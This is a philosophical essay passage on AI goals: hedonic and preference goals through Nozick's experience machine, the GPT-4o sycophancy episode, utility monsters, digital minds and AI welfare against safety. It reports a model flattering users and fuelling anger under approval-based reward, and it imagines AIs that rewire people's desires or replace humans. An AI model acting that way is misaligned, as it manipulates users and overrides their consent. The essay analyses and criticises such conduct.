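Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, take up both hedonic goals and this kind of repair. They ask readers to imagine an AI that is extremely powerful and follows its instructions literally. Suppose its designers define pleasure by the best neuroscience of the time, on which pleasure is a "gloss" that certain hotspots in the brain add to sensations. The AI could use drugs, surgery or nanotechnology to add the maximum gloss to every human sensation, which Muehlhauser and Helm compare to plugging everyone into Nozick's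 machine. Or it could rebuild people's brains so that one easily arranged experience, such as lying still on the ground, felt as good as possible. (If the goal covers any being that can feel pleasure, the AI may prefer to fill the world with happy digital minds.)

The comparison with Nozick is a bit loose. A person lying blissfully on the ground does not even have the illusion of writing a novel or making a friend, which Nozick's tank would provide. A reader could therefore be tempted by the tank and still be horrified by what this AI does.

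Telling the AI to satisfy people's desires does not obviously help. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that it could be easier to rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground than to build a utopia around their current desires. One person's desires often contradict each other, and different people's desires conflict, so no world could satisfy them all. But an AI that can edit desires can make them consistent and easy to satisfy.

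Powell's point still applies to today's AI systems, though they are much less literal than this imagined one. Language models usually understand that a person who asks to be happier doesn't want brain surgery, but a system can understand what people mean without having that as its goal.

### Five goals and two people

Suppose an AI can run Nozick's machine and must decide what to do about two people. Ana refuses the machine because she wants real friends and real work. Ben has thought it over, has no dependants, and asks to go in. The AI's decision depends on its goal:

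| Goal | Ana, who refuses | Ben, who asks |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise felt pleasure | Plugs her in | Plugs him in |
| Maximise expressed approval | Plugs her in if approval from inside counts; otherwise tries to talk her round | Plugs him in |
| Satisfy present preferences | Leaves her out | Plugs him in |
| Satisfy preferences that it may change | May make her want the machine, or something cheaper | Plugs him in, or makes him want something cheaper |
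| Promote a list of goods that includes knowledge and real relationships | Probably leaves her out | Probably keeps him out |

Expressed approval gives Ana very little protection. Once inside the machine, she would believe that her novel was selling well and her friends adored her, and she would give her life the highest rating. If only the approval she gives outside the machine counts, the AI still has a reason to tell her whatever will make her say yes.

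An AI that followed the list of goods would rightly keep Ana out of the machine, but it would do so because the machine lacks knowledge and friendship, when the reason should be that she refuses. It would therefore still keep her out if she changed her mind, and it would keep Ben out although he wants to go in. The table includes "probably" because the result depends on how the goods are weighted. If pleasure is also on the list, enough of it could outweigh everything else, and the AI would then put both of them in the machine.

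Only the goal of satisfying present preferences gives both people what they ask for, but people can be misinformed. Ana might refuse only because she wrongly thinks the machine often breaks down. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore favour ideal preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish they had. This brings back a milder form of the original danger, because an AI convinced that a better-informed Ana would accept could plug her in while she was still saying no. It would be safer to give Ana the missing information and ask her again. Muehlhauser and Helm also leave open how to work out anyone's ideal preferences, and how far different people's would agree.

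### Consent before and after

The examples of Ana and Ben help separate the complaint that life in the machine is worse from the complaint that somebody imposed it without consent. Both may apply if the AI plugs Ana in, but only the first is left if it plugs Ben in, and a hedonist will deny that life in the machine is worse.

A hedonist can still object to what happens to Ana, because hedonism is compatible with a side constraint against forcing benefits on people. Hedonists who are also classical utilitarians have weaker grounds to object. They can count her fear and anger as she goes in, but a lifetime of bliss outweighs a few minutes of distress.

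One inference from this comparison goes beyond what Muehlhauser, Helm or Yudkowsky argue. An AI that must respect people's preferences can take into account their refusal of Nozick's offer even if no one has proved hedonism false. People who refuse may be wrong about what is good for them, but they don't have to be right to withhold consent. A surgeon, for example, must respect a patient's refusal even of an operation that would have helped.

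In de Brigard's reversed scenarios, many students chose to stay in the machine. If people who were really in one behaved similarly, an AI could get the consent of many who would have refused by plugging them in first and asking afterwards, perhaps without lying to them. A rule that counts only consent given before the AI intervenes would prevent this.

But such a rule is hard to state precisely, because any conversation can change what a person wants. Ana's new preference should surely count if she changes her mind after reading an accurate description of the machine, but not if she changes it after the AI has spent a year making her lonely. One possible test is whether Ana, before the change, would have accepted that way of changing her mind. This test handles both cases but gives no clear answer for influences she has never thought about.

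### Better bliss

Much of the horror at hedonic goals comes from imagining motionless people with electrodes in their heads. Gómez Emilsson (2016) argues in *Wireheading Done Right* that this is wireheading done badly. The paper describes three kinds of euphoria: fast euphoria is energetic, like the effect of stimulants; slow euphoria is relaxed, like the effect of a massage; and spiritual euphoria comes from how a person represents the big picture. It argues that chasing any one of them fails. Drugs work less well with each dose, and withdrawal brings the opposite feeling. Electrodes avoid these problems but can lead people to neglect food, sleep and their children.

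Gómez Emilsson's solution is to redesign the brain so that each kind of euphoria temporarily dulls itself and makes another easier to reach. Two fictional people, Link and Leona, wake up full of energy and work hard, spend the afternoon in creative and spiritual states, and relax blissfully at night. They keep learning, see friends, and report having more agency than before. Nozick's objections to the experience machine have much less force against their lives, since they do things, have characters, and live in the real world.

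An AI with a hedonic goal probably would not produce people like Link and Leona. Gómez Emilsson wants blissful people to stay capable and sociable largely so that they can compete economically with "pure replicators", beings that care only about surviving and reproducing. A powerful AI that looked after everyone would remove the need to compete. If motionless bliss then took fewer resources or was slightly more intense, an AI with a hedonic goal would favour it. Someone who still preferred Link and Leona's life would have to value learning and friendship for more than the pleasure they bring.

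Hedonists can also say that people refuse the machine out of bias, either a preference for the status quo or an evolved suspicion of daydreams. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post suspects that if the machine existed and were easy to get, people wouldn't refuse for long and the streets would be deserted. That may be right, but many people also take up gambling or heroin, which doesn't show that either is good for them. Even if bias explains Ana's refusal, the AI has a reason to talk to her about it, not permission to ignore her answer.

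### Shared worlds and AI companions

Simulated lives differ a lot. Most of what people dislike about them depends on whether the person is alone or some of the other inhabitants are conscious, and on how mistaken the person is about both the simulated world and the one outside it.

An online game in which friends complete missions together does well on both, because the players have real company and know that the dragon is not real. A permanent shared simulation whose inhabitants had forgotten the outside world would be worse, but their friendships and quarrels would still be with real people. In the worst case, a physicist lives alone among unconscious simulated people and works happily for decades on data that the machine made up. She would be wrong even about the simulation she lived in. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post would give up some personal fun for real company, though he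 admits that once inside he wouldn't feel alone or believe that he was.

AI companions fall somewhere in between. Vlad's *Re-examining Nozick’s Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions* describes Replika, a chatbot that remembers what users tell it, asks about it later, and picks up their habits of speech. If a user often writes "gotcha", Replika starts to write it too. Users normally know that they are talking to software, so they are far less mistaken than Nozick's subject. They may still be wrong about whether the software cares about them. If it isn't conscious, a user with no other company is alone in the sense that matters here, however warm the conversation feels.

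Vlad thinks Nozick made the machine too easy to refuse by asking for two years at once. The harder test is a machine that people can use for an hour, with their memories intact, and leave whenever they like. Vlad expects many people to try it for amusement, come back to unwind, and find ordinary life duller by comparison. They might then neglect their friends and return to the machine because they are lonely. This prediction has no data behind it, and plenty of people play games for years without withdrawing from anyone. But it describes how preferences could change through a series of voluntary visits, without any single decision that looks like plugging in, and users may never have agreed to the outcome.

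### Approval as a training signal

In April 2025, OpenAI ran into a small version of the problem with expressed approval. It trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

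OpenAI's automated evaluations of the sycophantic model looked good before launch, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It finished releasing the update on April 25, began withdrawing it on April 28, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

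The model wasn't designed to put anyone in an experience machine, and users' ratings were only one signal among several. But approval still misled OpenAI twice, first as part of the reward during training and then as the reason for releasing the result. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Hibbard proposed much the same remedy in 2006. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure than a thumbs-up after one flattering answer, but the weakness in both proposals is that someone who had spent forty happy years in Nozick's tank would also report high long-term satisfaction.

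Newer guidance from OpenAI and Anthropic aims at more than satisfaction. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing and to avoid flattery and any engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. They accept reliance if the person "would endorse on reflection", a standard close to Muehlhauser and Helm's ideal preferences. They also want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and warn against paternalism. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

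OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version, which rests on five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is care for the circumstances of the people affected. In the earlier *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI committed to optimising answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue. It was wary of training models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be judging moral questions very broadly. Giving an AI a fixed list of goods raises a similar worry, since someone has to write the list.

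Both companies therefore combine respect for what people want with concern for how their lives go, and the two can conflict. Ana's case is easy because she wants real friends and they are probably good for her. It is less clear what a model should do for someone like Ben, who knowingly wants to spend every evening with an AI companion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

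Better guidance also helps only if training makes the model follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when the company trained and released the flattering update.

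## The utility monster and the claims of digital minds

An AI that knew exactly what was good for Ana and for Ben would still have to decide how to divide scarce resources between them. A utilitarian would give each unit to whoever would gain more from it.

Nozick's objection to this rule, the utility monster, takes up two sentences on page 41 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Spelled out, it runs:

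1. If utilitarianism is true, the right division of resources is the one that produces the greatest total welfare.
2. There could be a being that gains more welfare from any sacrifice by others than they lose.
3. If such a being existed, sacrificing everyone else to it would produce the greatest total.
4. Sacrificing everyone else to it would be wrong.
5. Therefore, utilitarianism is false.

The second premise requires only that such a being is possible, because utilitarians intend their theory to cover every situation. Suppose nine people and one monster share 100 units of food. Each person gets 10 points of welfare from the first unit, which keeps them alive, and 1 point from each further unit. The monster gets 20 points from every unit.

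| Division | Nine people | Monster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten units each | 171 | 200 | 371 |
| One unit for each person, 91 for the monster | 90 | 1,820 | 1,910 |
| Everything for the monster | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Someone who maximises the total will take even the unit that keeps each person alive. If the monster got only 8 points per unit, the second division would have the higher total, 818 to 800, because a person's first unit would then do more good than the monster's ninety-second. The monster doesn't have to be better off than anyone else, because the last division would still have the highest total if the monster's welfare were 5,000 points lower in every row.

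### A common scale

The example assumes that a point of the monster's welfare equals a point of a person's. It is hard to see where preference theory could get such a scale. The standard method, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, gives each outcome a number so that a consistent chooser always picks the gamble with the highest expected number. But multiplying all the numbers by 4, or adding 100 to them, leaves every choice the same. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that the method measures the strength of a preference only against the same agent's other preferences. If we divide the monster's numbers by 4, it will choose exactly as before, but it now gets 5 points per unit, and a total-maximiser will leave each person alive.

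One remedy is to rescale everyone's utility scores so that each being influences the result equally, which would rule out most monsters. Shulman and Bostrom object that a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a complex mind, and that the method ignores the emotions people normally use to judge how badly someone wants something. Weighting beings by their bargaining power would also limit a weak monster's influence, but it comes close to "might makes right".

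Hedonists have a more natural scale, the intensity of pleasure, though it may not allow for monsters either. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a list of objections to Shulman and Bostrom, Mathers doubts that one mind's best experience can be more intense than another's. A commenter replied that one could copy a human brain into a computer and change it in small steps, each making its experiences more intense. The commenter was less sure that there would be any fact about how much more intense they had become, which a total-maximiser needs to know. The commenter also pointed out that one being's worst pain might be 20 times as intense as its greatest pleasure, and another's 40 times, in which case no rescaling could equalise both their worst pains and their greatest pleasures. Mathers conceded that this probably refutes the simple version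 of the equal-intensity view.

These doubts don't help utilitarians much, because if gains and losses to different beings are not comparable in size, there is no utility monster but also no total welfare to maximise.

### An impossible monster and a suffering one

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit called Nozick's monster a "deep impossibility". To outweigh billions of people living in misery, it would need a life millions of times as worth living as anyone else's. Parfit thought nobody can imagine such a life, which casts doubt on any intuition about it.

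But Parfit also saw that a total can grow by adding people instead of improving their lives. Ten billion people with 100 points each have 1 trillion points. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 1 point each, have 2 trillion. Someone who maximises the total must prefer the second population, which Parfit called another utility monster, and one that is possible to imagine.

Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, also suspects that a single life can get only so good. Extending the monster's life doesn't get around this limit. It would seem irrational to give up fifty guaranteed extra years for a coin flip between a hundred extra years and instant death, so a hundred good years are probably worth less than twice as much as fifty. Suffering, however, seems to have no such limit. Chappell therefore imagines a monster that cannot die and is in agony at every moment. A resource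 that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this monster a year of torture. Chappell thinks that if there were a great pile of resources that nobody owned yet, it would very plausibly be right to give the monster all of it.

In this case one being's interests outweigh everyone else's combined, and the result does not seem absurd. So aggregation may not be what makes Nozick's original case seem absurd. Chappell suggests that people object to harming others for the sake of someone who is already well off. This is the intuition behind prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

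Some people may still prefer to spread benefits widely. Suppose the suffering monster is at −220 and nine other people are at −200, and each of ten resources can relieve either 2 points of the monster's suffering or 1 point of someone else's. Giving the monster all ten leaves everyone at −200. Giving one to each of the ten leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199. Chappell thinks the first division is fairer because the monster's need is greater, but admits that this could be wrong.

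Nozick would object instead that sacrificing some people for others violates a side constraint. Chappell sets this objection aside by starting with resources that nobody owns. Chappell would still defend relieving the monster if it meant taking what people already had and leaving them to die, but grants that this verdict is much less obvious. So although the suffering monster is a good reply to people who find it absurd for one being to outweigh many, it is a weak one to those who object to taking what people already have.

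### How digital minds could become super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom argue that computers could make the monster real. They consider "monster" a pejorative word and prefer super-beneficiary, meaning a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They describe nine routes, and these are the main ones:

| Route | Why digital minds could take it | Theory of welfare it needs |
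|---|---|---|
| Cheap copying | Software is quick to copy exactly wherever there is hardware | Any theory on which the copies have welfare |
| Subjective speed | Fast hardware could fit thousands of years of thought into one calendar year | Any theory on which welfare builds up over experienced time |
| Greater pleasure | Designers could leave out boredom and tolerance | Hedonism, or another theory that counts pleasure as a good |
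| Easily satisfied preferences | Designers could build a mind that wants only a certain red button pressed | Preference theory |

Part of the argument that digital minds could feel greater pleasure than humans is evolutionary. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating matters as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and engineers could build minds without this imbalance. Pleasure requires a conscious mind, but having easily satisfied preferences might not, if having a preference just means behaving in a goal-directed way.

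Some preference theorists would disregard a silly wish about a button, just as they disregard an obsession with counting blades of grass. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a designer could give digital minds ordinary desires for love, knowledge and achievement and satisfy them with few resources in virtual reality. That reply would not persuade Nozick, since the experience machine also offers virtual achievements, though it is stronger if the minds really befriend each other.

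Super-beneficiaries are also possible on theories of well-being that list several goods, because a digital mind could have more knowledge and deeper friendships than any human. But Mathers points out that a mind that never tired of one good might never move on to the others, and on some of these theories a good life needs a balance of goods.

Mathers's main objection is that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one being outweighing us with many beings doing so. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual that uses resources efficiently, but list being easy to copy as a way to become one. A billion copies may have more total welfare than humanity, but that does not make any of them more efficient than a human. Copying matters a great deal when each copy also needs few resources to run. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month keeps ten digital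 minds running for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

The distinction also affects the moral argument. The objection that it is absurd for one being to trump everyone else does not apply to a digital majority, because humans would then be the minority whose claims were weighed against everyone else's.

Experts seem to expect digital welfare to come mostly from large numbers of digital minds rather than from a few utility monsters. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, asking them to assume that the first conscious computer system would arrive by 2040. The median respondent expected minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare to account for 7.5% of all digital welfare ten years after that arrival, and the most common answer was zero. Yet the median forecast was also that digital minds would together match the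 welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take digital minds seriously.

### Basic income without utilitarianism

Non-utilitarians face this problem too. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income, which many people propose as a response to unemployment caused by AI. Suppose a state has 2,000 units a year to pay out, a human needs 10 units to survive, and a digital mind needs 0.1. With 100 human citizens, everyone gets 20 units. If 900 digital minds join them with an equal claim, everyone gets 2 units, which is twenty times what a digital mind needs but too little to keep a human alive.

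Mathers replies that treating people equally doesn't require paying them equally. Many states pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. On the same principle, the state could pay each human 10 units and each digital mind 0.1, at a total cost of 1,090. This is a good answer for 900 digital minds, but the money runs out at 10,000, and software can copy itself quickly.

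Something must therefore limit the copying or favour the humans. Shulman and Bostrom argue that limits on copying need not be discriminatory, because people would accept them for humans in the same position. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, states would probably ration births or make parents put up money in advance. They would also stop people from winning elections by cloning themselves, perhaps by making each person share a single vote with their copies.

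Any such rule needs a way to count minds. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, notes that one model on one cluster of chips might serve as a virtual friend to a hundred people. Shiller counts a hundred minds there, but a tax office might reasonably count one. The problem gets worse if minds merge or split. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) points out that comparing welfare before and after then requires a rule about what counts as the same agent.

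### Three ways to divide the future

Shulman and Bostrom do not conclude that humans should give everything up. They compare three divisions:

| Division | For a total utilitarian | For an ordinary human |
|---|---|---|
| A: everything to humans | Far from the best | Best |
| B: everything to super-beneficiaries | Best | Disastrous |
| C: 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% as good as B | Perhaps 90% or more as good as A |

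Division C looks attractive to anyone who is unsure which moral theory is right or would rather not fight over it. The 90% figure depends on the enormous wealth that digital minds might create. If they made the economy a million times larger, 0.01% of it would still be a hundred times what humans have today.

Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they reach 90%. Presumably they think extra wealth does little for people who are already very rich. But Bostrom suggested in an earlier paper that future humans might find expensive new ways to live extremely well, in which case going without the other 99.99% would be a real loss to them.

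In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) repeat the comparison but tentatively suggest more generous minimums. They find it plausible that everyone should have access to a fantastically good life, and somewhat less plausible that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of all accessible resources, such as 10%. Ten percent is a thousand times the human share in division C.

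Agreeing in advance on how to divide resources is easier than keeping to the agreement. Once the super-beneficiaries exist, any resources that humans keep could do more good if given to them, and humans may be too weak to defend their share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold the agreement. They admit that engineering the other party's consent may be objectionable in itself, just as engineering one's children's wishes would be, but reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences.

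### Why prioritarians would still replace us

Prioritarianism counts gains to the well-off for less, which fits the objection that Nozick's monster is already well off, but it protects humans from super-beneficiaries only while the number of beings stays fixed. A typical prioritarian formula takes the square root of each being's welfare before adding. Suppose the resources that keep one happy human at 100 points could instead support ten digital minds at 10,000 points each. The human contributes √100 = 10 to the prioritarian total, and the digital minds contribute 10 × √10,000 = 1,000. Replacing the human therefore raises the total, and the same reasoning applies to each remaining human until no humans are left. Even a rule that ignored all welfare above the human level would favour replacement, because the ten digital minds would contribute 10 each, or 100 in total.

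Group prioritarianism, a proposal from 2024, is designed to block this. Its first step is to add up the welfare within each group, and only then does it apply the square root, or some other function that flattens out, to each group's total. Suppose digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, and let *x* be the percentage of resources that goes to humans and *y* the percentage that goes to digital minds. The best division is the one that maximises

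√(1000*y*) + √*x*, where *x* + *y* = 100.

The best division is the one where moving a little from one group to the other makes no difference, which happens when *y* is 1,000 times *x*. Humans then get 1/1,001 of the total, or about 0.1%. If digital minds were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get about 0.01%, as in Shulman and Bostrom's division C. With a logarithm instead of a square root, the quantity to maximise is log(1000*y*) + log *x*, which equals log 1000 + log *y* + log *x*. The efficiency of digital minds then only adds the constant log 1000, which doesn't affect the division, so each group gets half.

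The gap between 0.1% and 50% comes entirely from the choice of function, and neither function is entirely satisfactory. With the square root, wiping out humanity and giving its share to the digital minds would lower the overall score from about 316.4 to 316.2, a loss of 0.05%. With the logarithm, the score falls without limit as the human share approaches zero, so no benefit to any number of digital minds could make up for the loss of humanity.

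The result also depends on what counts as a group. If every individual is a group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to a single group, it becomes something like utilitarianism. If digital minds come in nine kinds and each kind counts separately, the logarithm gives ten groups equal shares, and the human share drops from half to a tenth. The proposal counts groups that help explain large differences in welfare, but it leaves a full theory of groups for later. Meanwhile, it lets judgements about fair shares help decide which groups count, which makes it hard to use the theory to settle a dispute about fair shares.

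Splitting a group can even raise the score. One group with 1,000 points contributes √1,000, or about 32, while two groups with 500 points each contribute about 45 together. To avoid rewarding a society for dividing its members by oppressing some of them, the proposal treats populations with different groups as incomparable, so the oppression counts as making the world neither better nor worse.

### An AI that maximises total welfare

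A powerful AI whose goal was to give existing people pleasure might plug Ana into an experience machine. If its goal were to maximise total welfare, it might have no use for her. If digital minds produce 1,000 times as much welfare per unit of energy as Ana does, the AI has reason to build them and give them her share of the energy.

An AI that maximized welfare could also create minds that don't resemble people. Shulman and Bostrom observe that much of the human cortex processes detailed visual information, although blind people can be just as aware as anyone else. An AI that measured welfare by pleasure could save resources by leaving out vision, and then memory, curiosity and anything else that didn't add to the pleasure. The result would be what some writers call hedonium, matter arranged only to produce as much pleasure as possible. Mathers doubts that a mind that never tired of a pleasure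 could function, because it might repeat the same experience forever. This would not be a drawback for hedonium, since other machines could do the work. An AI that measured welfare by satisfied preferences might instead build vast numbers of simple minds with preferences that are already satisfied, such as a preference for there to be at least fourteen stars.

Division C would not satisfy such an AI. A human utilitarian with doubts about utilitarianism may gladly leave 0.01% of the total to humans, but a strict maximiser has no reason to do so.

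The designers could tell the AI to count only people who already exist, which would remove its reason to create new minds. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up this kind of view as "making people happy, not making happy people". Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version gives us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. Mathers replies that someone can consider creating happy people neutral without believing that an act is good only if it makes some particular person better off. Still, the restriction helps only until somebody else builds a super-beneficiary, because the AI would then have to count its welfare as that of an existing being.

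### Keeping AI safe and treating it well

Testing an AI, confining it and correcting its goals are obvious precautions against danger, but they may wrong the AI if it has welfare of its own. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates this with Emma, a fictional computer emulation of a human brain. The company that builds her repeatedly tricks her into thinking she has escaped, to see whether she will turn on humans. When she makes the wrong choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again, and many copies of her never leave the laboratory.

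Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company may wrong Emma: by creating her, destroying her copies, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her political rights. These wrongs do not depend on Emma having superhuman welfare. The company also could not make up for them by giving later copies happy lives, just as a thief could not make up for robbing one person by giving a generous gift to another. This is close to Nozick's objection to sacrificing some people for others, except that here humans benefit.

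If the company designed Emma to consent, it would have to shape her mind before she could agree to it, and her consent could hardly be informed while the tests depended on deceiving her.

Researchers disagree about whether any present AI system has welfare. Shiller writes that current systems could matter morally only if most mainstream theories are wrong or the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way. Bostrom and Shulman are more open to the idea, and note that many popular accounts of consciousness and moral status are consistent with some existing systems having a degree of both. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) puts the probability that AI is conscious at approximately zero and treats a superintelligence purely as a powerful tool to control.

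Bradley and Saad think that even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's is enough to require a justification. In their story, one stage of testing adds up to about 10 billion subjective years across her copies, so a 1% chance amounts to an expected 100 million years of possible mistreatment. Such an estimate is much less secure for a language model, because it is unclear what would count as a year of experience or as harm.

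AI safety and good treatment of AI systems may not always conflict. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that welfare-like states, if AI systems have them, will affect how the systems behave whether or not those states matter morally, so safety researchers have their own reason to study them. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) focuses more on the trade-offs, because reducing existential risk typically means putting an AI's goals, resources and even sense of its own worth under human control. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed disagreed about whether safety and good treatment would mostly conflict. Some expected tools for reading an AI's internal states to serve both purposes, while others feared that monitoring and shutdowns would harm digital minds.

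Bradley and Saad would prefer a global pause on more advanced systems until there is a plan for both problems, but they recognise that this may be unrealistic. Their more modest suggestions include a tax on AI use, calculated by multiplying two scores. One score measures how strongly a system shows signs of moral status, and the other measures how badly its users would be mistreating it if it had that status.
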